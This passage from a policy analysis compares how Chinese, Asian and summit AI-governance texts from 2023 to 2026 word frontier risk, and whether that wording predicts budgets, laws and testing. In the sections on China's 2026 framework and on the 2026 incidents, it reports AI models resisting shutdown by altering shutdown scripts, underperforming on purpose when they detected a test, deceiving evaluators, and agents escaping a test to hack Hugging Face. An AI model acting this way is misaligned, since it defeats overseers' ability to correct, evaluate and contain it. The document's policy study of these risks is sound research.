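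The phrase "loss of control" appears once, but this is a false hit because the sentence concerns possible failures from misuse or outside attack in self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and similar uses. Two pages later, the committee does warn of AI acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans". The search finds that sentence only because it contains the word "self-replication".

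Chinese usage may be part of the reason. Tsinghua University's *人工智能风险相关术语研究（二）* (2025), a glossary of AI risk terms, notes that Chinese writing has no settled definition of "loss of control" for AI. The glossary distinguishes two meanings, one in which a thing stops behaving as its rules require and another in which people lose the ability to manage it. A runaway car easily fits the first meaning, while a model that seizes control fits both.

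The last of the framework's 26 risks is that AI becomes uncontrollable "in the future". It is listed under "ethical risks", after discrimination and challenges to the traditional social order. The summary table gives one countermeasure for it, that AI systems in key sectors should have emergency controls. This is a demand on whoever runs those systems, so the wording scores 2 on the strength scale.

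The committee seems to have borrowed its wording on weapons from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which described models that could help non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" weapons of mass destruction. The Chinese text has the same four verbs in the same order, and both documents go on to mention cyberattacks against "a wide range of potential targets", so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The Chinese passage has remained in place since the order was revoked.

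Borrowed wording is weaker evidence of a government's worries than wording its own officials developed. But the committee chose what to borrow, and it added countermeasures, including removing sensitive weapons data from training sets.

None of the 14 testing hits concerns a test for weapons knowledge or for behaviour that escapes control. The committee told developers to run regular safety tests, define what they are testing for, and write up the results. It also wanted to register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", but gave no number. This threshold resembles those the Seoul ministers had discussed four months earlier, but the passage does not mention a danger and scores 0.

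### How much the 2025 version added

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment analysis, describes the second version as a significant evolution in the risks it covers, with the misuse of weapons as one example. But the countermeasure it quotes, about excluding weapons data from training, appears in the same words in the 2024 text.

Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, quotes the 2025 framework's best-known sentence about control, which describes AI that acquires resources, replicates itself, develops self-awareness and vies with humanity for control. All four ideas were already in the 2024 version of the sentence. The committee added a trigger, a sudden "leap" in intelligence beyond what anyone expected.

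Other changes were more substantial:

- **A principle.** The committee added a fifth governing principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control.
- **An appendix.** A new list of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI begins with human control, and people are to keep "the final decision-making authority".
- **Countermeasures.** For extreme situations the committee proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control".
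- **An explanation of the weapons risk.** Models learn from broad data that includes weapons knowledge, and can look up more, so extremists might get it from them.

Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whose commentary Sheehan and Singer cite, thought the discussion of extreme risks was among the most important updates and wrote that it brought existential risks into policy considerations. That seems a fair description of the emphasis, because a danger that had been the last item in a list became a principle for the whole document.

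The search lists would give wrong results for this version. In the official English, one risk is "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". A search would count this as loss of control, but the danger is terrorists with weapons, which belongs under severe harm. The severe-harm list would also miss the top level of the new five-level risk scale, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates as "extremely serious risk", because "serious" isn't on the list. The list missed the dangers in the September call and the Paris Call for the same reason.

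Jiang's quotations also differ from the official English translation that Sheehan and Singer use. In the official version, extremist groups "may be able to acquire relevant knowledge", while in Jiang's, capabilities "could be exploited by extremists or terrorists". The meaning is close, but a researcher who filled gaps in one version with sentences from the other would be mixing two translators' word choices in the same count.

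### From a future possibility to reported incidents

The latest version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, appeared on 14 September 2026. Three passages near the beginning go further than their 2024 equivalents.

In the preface, the committee observes that AI has begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help to improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of progress will outrun human prediction and control. The governing principles now include work on shared norms for dealing with AI's "catastrophic risks" (*zainanxing fengxian*), a phrase with no equivalent in the 2024 principles. The 2024 principles included a promise of timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the new version adds risks to human survival and development.

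The commitment to work on norms scores 3 because the committee states an intention but not who will do the work or by when. The word "catastrophic" disappeared from the summit texts after Bletchley but appears in a Chinese standards document three years later.

Loss of control still appears as a wider social danger, but the committee now also lists uncontrolled behaviour near the front, among the inherent risks of models. It describes models that take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, deliberately performed worse once they detected a test, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

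| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of loss of control | Last of 26 risks | A governing principle, and first in an appendix | A governing principle, and among the inherent risks of models |
| What AI might do | Copy itself, seek power, seize control | Much the same, after a sudden leap in intelligence | Also deceive evaluators, resist shutdown, break into outside systems |
| Evidence offered | None | Recent technical progress | Reported incidents |
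| Main response | Emergency controls in key sectors | Circuit breakers, "one-click control" | A separate framework for managing the risks of AI agents |

The third row probably explains much of the change. The incidents of 2026 gave officials everywhere concrete events to write about. Støre and Stubb's call came a week after TC260 published its box and contained nearly the same list, so Chinese officials had evidently noticed the same events.

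The 2025 additions came before the incidents, so the incidents can't explain them. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also describes Chinese policymakers as having prepared for some of these risks before American warnings drew attention to them.

Comparing raw keyword counts would exaggerate the growth in frontier-risk language, because the English half of the 2026 document is about 80 pages long, against 27 for the 2024 version. The additions also include a lot about robots. One passage warns that a single unit going out of control (*shikong*) in a warehouse or a fleet of vehicles could set off a chain of accidents. The same Chinese word is used for AI escaping human control, and a program can't distinguish the two meanings. Changes in where the language appears and what it says are safer evidence than the rate at which it appears.

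The document remains guidance. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes Wen Yuheng, a law scholar, who called the document a benchmark that regulators may follow and thought its main advance was its attention to agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Sheehan and Singer caution that the 2025 version's list of nearly thirty risks doesn't show which ones the Communist Party cares about most. Control of political content has driven China's binding rules so far, and they expect that to continue.

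### Chinese texts for foreign and for domestic readers

A cynic might expect China to write about catastrophe for foreigners and about growth for its own officials. The documents don't divide that way.

China's texts for foreign readers mostly offer access and cooperation, but President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 also mentions risk. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) summarises it as asking governments to prevent risks and to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. This wording is broad enough to include ordinary faults, such as those of a chatbot.

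China presented an "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative" at the UN in September 2025, a week after the second framework came out. Sheehan and Singer call it a relatively vague invitation for other countries to spread AI through their economies, as China is doing.

The newest text of this kind is the AI cooperation action plan that ministries released at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026) lists eight actions in the plan. One is about safety governance, and the others cover data, computing power, open-source models, applications, training, standards and AI for good. The plan's stated purpose is to answer UN calls for cooperation, narrower digital divides and sustainable development. Judging by the digest's outline, the plan has more in common with the New Delhi declaration than with the framework that followed two months later.

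China does use one phrase with both audiences. In Washington in September 2026, Xi said that AI must be "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). China's vice-minister of technology had said much the same at Bletchley, and the fifth principle of the 2026 framework uses the same phrase. The wording seems to have stayed the same for three years while the technical detail behind it grew, so a search for "human control" alone would find almost no change.

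This analysis depends on treating the frameworks as domestic documents, which is debatable. TC260 wrote the first to carry out Xi's global initiative and translated every version into English. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* presents the second as aiding multilateral cooperation. But Sheehan and Singer point out that officials launched the second version at a national cybersecurity week rather than at the UN, and that the first had quickly led to work on Chinese technical standards. They conclude that the second version's main audience is domestic. The 2026 version also appeared at the cybersecurity week, which supports their conclusion.

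If the frameworks were classified as written for foreign audiences instead, the contrast would reverse, and nearly all the frontier-risk language above would fall in the foreign category. A researcher should publish the result under both classifications. The domestic classification is more convincing, because the frameworks include pages of advice on plug-ins and passwords that a document meant to impress diplomats wouldn't need.

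The two sides in Washington also agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to the White House. If Chinese translators adopt the term, English versions of later Chinese documents will need the same correction as American documents.

### Did the growth plans stay silent?

There is much less evidence on Chinese growth plans. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 as a drive to spread AI through the economy and society. The academy's own view is that development needs a "safety core". The matching rules exclude summaries, so the academy's description can't be used to judge whether the plan addresses frontier risk.

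China's current five-year plan covers the whole economy, from farming to defence, so AI can take up only a small part of it and loss of control a sentence at most. The rate of frontier-risk language per 1,000 words would be close to zero whatever officials believed. It is more useful to read the AI passages of successive five-year plans in full and compare them.

Some Chinese policy documents from 2026 address both growth and safety. In May, three agencies issued a policy on AI agents whose title refers to both "standardized application" and "innovative development", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. In late July, according to *网信产业动态周报*, the standards authorities approved work on a compulsory national standard for the safe use of agents. The planning agency also promised to speed up an AI law that would keep a "dynamic balance" between development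 and safety.

Chinese official writing often pairs the words "development" and "safety", including in the first principle of the 2024 framework. The pair scores 0 under the codebook because it names no danger. If every appearance counted as a mention of safety, Chinese growth plans would contain many such mentions.

### India

In July 2024, six weeks after the Seoul summit, India hosted ministers from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group of governments that works with the OECD. Their declaration, GPAI (2024), is mostly about merging the group's work with the OECD's, but its second paragraph acknowledges "emerging risks and challenges posed by AI systems, particularly advanced AI systems", and mentions safety, security and "potential malicious uses".

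It is useful to set this beside the summit declaration that came out of the same city 19 months later.

| | GPAI, July 2024 | AI Impact Summit, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | About 790 | 891 |
| "Risk" | 3 (3.8) | 0 |
| "Safety" | 2 (2.5) | 0 |
| "Safe" as a separate word | 4 (5.1) | 0 |
| Three families together | 0 | 0 |

All three hits for "risk" are in the second paragraph, and one of the two for "safety" is in the name of the Bletchley summit. The ministers did not mention catastrophe, loss of control or tests. Whether their paragraph counts as a reference to severe harm depends on how a coder reads "malicious uses", which could mean bioweapons or spam. A strict coder would score it 0 and a generous one 2. Even a score of 2 would put it well below what ministers had agreed in Seoul.

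India's government had hosted the July 2024 GPAI meeting and endorsed a text that used "safe, secure and trustworthy" four times, so the later omission of "safe" can't reflect a settled Indian objection to the phrase. India's view may have changed between the two meetings, but the change in which governments took part is at least as likely an explanation. China isn't a member of GPAI, and the American delegation in July 2024 still represented the Biden administration.

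India's AI Governance Guidelines, which address risk and set up an AI Safety Institute, were published in November 2025, between the two declarations. The summit declaration three months later was silent on risk and safety, so it did not match India's guidance to its own companies and officials, at least in the use of those two words. Commentators who treated the declaration as India's position on safety should have used the guidelines instead.

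Judging the three families would require the wording of the guidelines themselves and an earlier document to compare them with. India's last national AI strategy dates from 2018, too early to be useful. The draft guidelines that the technology ministry released for consultation in January 2025 are a closer match, but that comparison would cover only ten months and would mix a draft with a final text.

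### Japan and South Korea

Japan's two main documents have different purposes. The AI business guidelines of April 2024 advise companies on managing AI, while the AI Basic Plan of December 2025 sets out what the government intends to do.

Japan's guidelines build on the Hiroshima code of conduct, which the G7 wrote in 2023 while Japan was chair. Any wording in the guidelines on self-replicating models or weapons could therefore have come from a joint text that Japan had already accepted, much as TC260's passage on weapons seems to have come from Washington. Such wording would still count, because Japanese ministries chose to include it, but it wouldn't be independent of the G7 evidence.

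A better comparison would use successive editions of the guidelines, which the ministries have revised since 2024. Each edition has the same authors and readers, so Japan could be measured almost as neatly as China. The clearest Japanese evidence for 2026 is the country's late signature on the Paris Call, which is another joint text.

South Korea's best-known document, the AI Basic Act, is a law that has been in force since January 2026. It puts safety duties on operators of AI systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Like the EU's AI Act, it belongs in a separate series from any national plan.

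South Korea's joint statement with Britain in December 2025 mentions "AI safety research", a small sign of continuity with the Seoul summit, which South Korea co-hosted. The statement doesn't show how South Korea writes about severe harm in a plan for its own economy.

### Singapore

Singapore publishes its strategies in English, so they need no translation. But National AI Strategy 2.0 is an awkward baseline because it came out in December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, when interest in frontier risk was close to its height. Any later plan will probably seem to give frontier risk less attention by comparison, and the previous strategy, from 2019, is too old to show what Singapore wrote just before the summit.

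*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a more recent text by researchers, recommends subjects for scientists to work on. It has sections on "loss-of-control risk assessment", evaluating systems, and secure facilities for those evaluations. Two of the three families appear in the table of contents alone, which makes it one of the most explicit 2026 texts named after a capital city.

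The document is still an agenda for scientists. A government can host such a document without adopting any of it, so it is better compared with the 2025 edition than with a national strategy. It still covers frontier risk, with "safety" in the main title and loss of control discussed a few pages later, even though the "Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem" of its subtitle is close to New Delhi's "secure, trustworthy and robust AI".

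### Verdicts

The table uses the same verdicts as the one for Western governments, with "strengthened" added for wording that became more prominent or more specific.

| Government | Severe harm | Loss of control | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, technical frameworks | Held steady on weapons from 2024 to 2025, with more explanation; "catastrophic" risk in the 2026 principles | Strengthened in 2025 and again in 2026 | General safety tests in 2024; no verdict on tests for dangerous abilities |
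| China, growth plans | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| India | No verdict; domestic guidelines address risk in general | No verdict | No verdict; a safety institute set up |
| Japan | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| South Korea | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Singapore | No verdict | No verdict on strategies; present in the 2026 research agenda | No verdict on strategies; present in the 2026 research agenda |

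## When wording predicts policy and when it does not

Commentators broadly agree that the summit texts lost their wording on frontier risk, but disagree about whether policy also changed and whether the loss was bad.

### Rival readings

Kraus thinks governments really did retreat from safety, and he attributes this to the Trump administration, competition with China, industry lobbying and AI's growing profits. In August 2025 he predicted that leaders who did nothing might end up "scrambling to act under intense time pressure".

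In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet similarly called the Paris summit "a setback for global AI risk management". They based this mostly on the event rather than the statement. Banners in the main hall promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction", and the organisers included no follow-up with the companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. But Campos and Touzet expected some safety work to continue in Britain and the EU, and suggested that a new forum might have to replace the summits.

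The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, writing in *Expert Comment*, also described the Paris statement as a "welcome shift away" from rhetoric about existential threats and towards subjects such as human rights, sustainability and work. They argued, among other things, that calls for safety regulation often come from large technology companies, which would benefit if the rules kept out smaller rivals. They were not asking for less regulation, though, and they called the summit a missed opportunity.

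Commentators at Brookings doubt that the work changed as much as the wording. They pointed out that American budget officials had told federal agencies in April 2025 to prioritise AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient", and that the renamed American institute still convened the international network. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation to New Delhi, had a similar doubt, although he wanted the change to be real. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) welcomed the summits' move from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but wondered whether it was much more than "cosmetic". He said too many international forums still had "a general atmosphere of fear".

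The Oxford argument is partly about which harms deserve attention, and no record of budgets and laws can settle that. The dispute between Kraus and Brookings is easier to test because it concerns what governments did.

### Are the words cheap?

Sceptics argue that governments lose nothing by making or breaking a non-binding promise, so they will sign whether or not they intend to act, and their wording does not help predict later policy. Kratsios warned against international efforts that are "purely symbolic". Campaigners who want much stronger rules have a related worry. Aguirre (2026), responding for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement*, welcomed world leaders' appeals at the UN that September but wrote that the situation "requires practical solutions".

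The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris, which suggests that governments expect the wording to have some consequences, perhaps because opponents and journalists will quote it back at them.

The usual reply to the sceptics is that declarations set agendas and create bodies that outlast them. The Seoul ministers supported further editions of an international scientific report on AI safety. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited that report when he explained why dangers might come from AI models themselves. Britain's institute is a better example. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a warning from the institute to a parliamentary committee and credited Rishi Sunak, prime minister at the time of Bletchley, with setting it up. Byrne (2026) published the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

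Wording can predict policy without causing it. The Bletchley Declaration, for example, didn't create the institute. Kraus notes that Britain had announced £100 million for a predecessor, the Foundation Model Taskforce, earlier in 2023. Sunak's government wanted both a summit on AI safety and an organisation to study it, so the declaration's strong wording and the institute probably had the same cause. Someone who read only the declaration would still have guessed correctly that Britain was about to spend money on testing.

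### The thresholds ministers planned in Seoul

On 22 May 2024, ministers at the Seoul summit aimed to prepare proposals on thresholds for severe risk before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The UK government announced that countries had agreed "for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, said governments would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe".

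No shared thresholds seem to have followed. The Paris statement has none, and 19 months later the leaders behind the September call were still treating them as future work. In the text published by the President of the Republic of Finland, they mentioned capability thresholds but didn't say what these were or who would set them. Officials may have exchanged proposals privately before Paris. The ministers had promised only an "ambition", so they could argue that they kept their word. But their sentence was the strongest on frontier risk in any of the summit texts, with a strength score of 4, and it did not predict joint policy.

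The companies at Seoul delivered more. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve had published safety frameworks after the summit. They scored each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. The standard is demanding, since a company that adopted every best practice found among its competitors would score only 54 per cent.

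Every company scored below 25 per cent for stating how much risk it would accept. Many set their thresholds using words such as "severe", which the ministers had planned to define, and gave no measurable condition. Campos worked on both this study and the RUSI commentary, so they aren't independent assessments of what followed Seoul.

Although the frameworks are weak, they have become part of regulation. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers who sign the EU's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework.

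Based on the strength scores, we would have expected the opposite. The Seoul leaders only noted the companies' pledge, wording that scores 1, but the pledge led to more than the ministers' wording, which scores 4. One likely reason is that a company can publish a framework by itself, while shared thresholds needed agreement among 27 countries and the EU. Some companies already had frameworks before Seoul, so the pledge was only partly responsible.

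### Britain's institute after "safety"

Kyle announced the AI Safety Institute's new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the priorities that the institute's staff had "always focussed on". He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

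"Always" was an overstatement, given the institute's earlier plans to study bias and misinformation. But Kyle (2025) also warned, in the statement and in a letter the same day to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that risks might come "from the models themselves" and not only from people misusing them. So Britain dropped "safety" from the institute's name but kept loss of control among its subjects, unlike the American plan of July 2025.

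Anyone who took the new name as a sign of coming cuts would have been wrong:

- **Money and staff.** By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Its research covered whether models could copy themselves or evade attempts to control them.
- **Testing.** According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its evaluations go back to November 2023. It had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, as reported in MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).
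- **Early access.** In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among "only a handful of organisations" with access to the Mythos and Fable models before their release. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the exchange.
- **New funding.** HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), dated 24 October, promised the institute another £120 million. A separate £165 million would go to protection against biological threats.

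The Treasury stated the £120 million as a total rather than a yearly figure, so it can't be compared directly with the £66 million. Even so, the work clearly continued under the new name.

The institute's legal powers are a different case. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give the institute binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025) answered for the government in *AI Security Institute* by describing its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research". In September 2026 Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told another committee chair that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

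Two months later, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed a lack of statutory powers for access to models among the gaps in Britain's approach. It also has chapters on mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop".

So Kraus was right that Britain was delaying legislation, and Brookings was right that testing work had survived. Which account better describes British policy depends on whether "policy" means laws or testing work. The same distinction helps in comparing explanations for Britain's refusal to sign the declaration in Paris. Campos and Touzet thought the refusal may have reflected loyalty to Bletchley, which fits the testing record. Tasioulas and colleagues attributed it to alignment with Washington and a preference for lighter regulation, which fits the lack of new law.

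### Europe's powers after a silent summit text

In February 2026 the European Commission, on behalf of the EU, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which does not address risk or safety. On 2 August the Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Next Web reported that month, in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

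The signatories named no danger in February, but by August one of them had far stronger powers over frontier developers than any summit text had proposed. In that order, the two events make wording seem useless as a guide to policy.

But European legislators adopted the AI Act in 2024 and wrote the date for these powers into it, so the powers were due to take effect regardless of what was agreed in New Delhi. If we date the policy by when legislators decided it, the nearest summit texts are those from Bletchley and Seoul, which discuss frontier risk extensively. The same law then looks like evidence that frontier-risk language and policy are linked.

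The date of decision suits this question better because it reflects what legislators wanted at the time. Using it still doesn't show that Bletchley caused the Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021.

The EU may have accepted a declaration that was silent on frontier risk so easily because it already had a law. A government in that position loses little by endorsing such a declaration, while one that relies on voluntary cooperation might need the declaration more. If so, weak joint wording could sometimes come from governments with strong domestic rules, though one case is too few to say how often.

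### Washington in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026 Kratsios told the summit that the United States would "totally reject global governance of AI". India published the declaration the next day, with the United States among its endorsers. The White House seems to have stood by the speech, because its *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) includes "the rejection of global governance" in its summary of his remarks.

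The United States also agreed a separate text with India that day. Arab News quoted the two governments as wanting an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". That text is probably a better source on American priorities in February 2026 than a declaration that some 90 governments and organisations endorsed.

Brookings suggested that by endorsing the declaration Washington might have shown "some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", and its commentators cited Kratsios as having described regulatory and other frameworks as a "necessity". In the speech, Kratsios used that word about countries' strategic autonomy. He did call such frameworks "necessary to earn the public's trust", but his example was American, a national framework to protect children, prevent censorship, respect intellectual property and safeguard workers.

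The Paris Call of November 2026 was a test of the Brookings suggestion, because it was the sort of voluntary text that Washington might have joined. The United States didn't sign it, so the speech was a better guide to American diplomacy than the New Delhi signature.

Kratsios's remarks were a poor guide to US domestic policy by the summer, although a government's own statements are usually better evidence than a joint text. He said that focusing on "safety and speculative risks" would hold back competition and entrench the largest companies. Less than four months later, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for testing models before release, and in September he signed an accord with wording about models that hack systems in unintended ways.

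### Did the incidents change the wording?

The American reversal raises the possibility that events change both wording and policy. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from Onwurah to the AI minister, describes the best-documented event. She wrote that in July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. She asked whether voluntary commitments from companies were still enough.

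| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump orders voluntary government testing of advanced models |
| July | OpenAI agents escape a test and hack Hugging Face |
| 4 September | Onwurah writes to the minister |
| 14 September | China's standards committee publishes a framework that cites incidents |
| 21 September | Leaders publish the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |
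| 24 October | Britain announces more money for its institute |
| 9 November | France hosts the signing of the Paris Call |
| 30 November | Burnham sets out four principles for AI |

The order of events fits the idea well. The September call came about two months after the Hugging Face incident, and in it leaders cited incidents of this kind as a reason to act. In the Paris Call, published by the Dutch government, the signatories wanted to share information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and agree on how to classify them.

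The two Paris texts make the comparison sharper because France hosted both. The statement from the February 2025 summit, which France co-chaired, has no frontier-risk language, while the Paris Call, 21 months later, has a good deal. Emmanuel Macron was president both times, so his government's general attitude to AI can't explain the difference unless it changed in between. The signatories and the format did change, so the incidents aren't the only possible explanation.

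Warnings without incidents had achieved little in 2025. The Paris summit statement had no sentence on severe risk, even though about 100 scientists had contributed to the international safety report published before the summit, and RUSI's commentators noted that developers themselves were warning of misuse and accidents. Politicians apparently found it easier to set aside a report about what models might do than news of what models had done.

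But the incidents explain only part of the change. Trump signed his testing order before July, and Chinese officials had already strengthened their wording on loss of control in 2025. Burnham gave several other reasons for what he called a "change in our posture". In the transcript Byrne published, Burnham said that British organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He had also spoken to leading AI companies, some of which thought intervention was needed.

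Burnham's remaining evidence was the institute's letter of 29 November. Its staff had told him that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The first of his four principles is human control at every level, and the others are transparency, independent verification and using AI for good. Policy seems to have come before wording in this case, since Britain had funded the institute, a testing body, for three years before it supplied the prime minister's language.

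Funding also followed the incidents. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported the October funding alongside concern about security incidents during tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. If incidents raise both budgets and frontier-risk language, the two will rise together even if neither affects the other.

### A fairer test

These four cases show that wording and policy can differ, but not how often they do. A fairer test would follow the same governments every year and compare the scored wording of their national documents with their policy decisions the next year. Joint texts are unsuitable because all signatories get the same score, even if their policies have nothing in common.

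| Type of action | What to record | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets | Money approved for testing and safety research, per year and after inflation | Treating a total for several years as one year's money |
| Laws | The date on which legislators adopted a binding duty | Using the date on which it took effect |
| Testing agreements | Whether officials can test models before release, and how many they tested | Counting a signed agreement that led to no tests |
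| Incident rules | Whether companies must report, to whom and how quickly | Counting a voluntary scheme as a duty |

The people who score governments' actions shouldn't see the wording scores. Someone who knows that a government wrote boldly about loss of control may score its later actions too generously.

For each type of action, the comparison can take this form:

**action next year = a + (b × wording this year) + (c × action this year) + year effect + error**

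The main coefficient, *b*, measures whether stronger wording is associated with more action later. The constant *a* is the starting level. The term with *c* accounts for habit, since a government that already has an institute will probably keep funding it and writing about it. Without that term, spending that Britain would have continued anyway would be attributed to its wording. The year effect accounts for events that affect every government at once, such as the incidents of 2026.

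The same test is worth running in reverse, to see whether action in one year predicts wording in the next. Burnham's use of the institute's letter suggests that predictions in this direction might be at least as accurate.

### A dozen governments and four years

Suppose a researcher scores the wording of 12 governments once a year from 2023 to 2026. Only 36 of the 48 scores can be paired with an outcome in the following year, because the decisions that follow the 2026 wording won't be made until 2027. The 36 pairs also aren't independent, because a government's policy in one year resembles its policy the year before, and all 12 governments went through the same three year-to-year transitions.

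It is safer to treat this as evidence about 12 governments, which is so few that wording could look like a useful guide by chance. Suppose six of them strengthened their wording, and four of those six passed a law on frontier AI over the following year, compared with two of the other six. If we shuffled the six laws among the 12 governments at random, we would get a gap at least that large in the same direction about 28 per cent of the time.

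A split of five laws to one would be more convincing, since chance would produce it only about 4 per cent of the time. But the conclusion would depend on how a coder classified one country's law. If the coder decided that one of the five wasn't really about frontier AI, the figure would go back up to 12 per cent.

The real data are also much thinner than in this example. Most of the governments in the national strategy sections have no suitable pair of documents for judging change, so their wording scores would be missing or doubtful. Only a very strong link between wording and policy would be clear in the remaining data, so failing to find a link wouldn't mean that none existed.

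Because there are so few governments, we may learn more by tracking individual promises than by running a regression. In the Paris Call, for example, governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. Britain signed, and within days the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed whistleblower protection among the gaps in Britain's approach. By November 2027 anyone will be able to check whether Britain has closed that gap, and whether Australia, which signed in September but not in November, has done the same without promising to.
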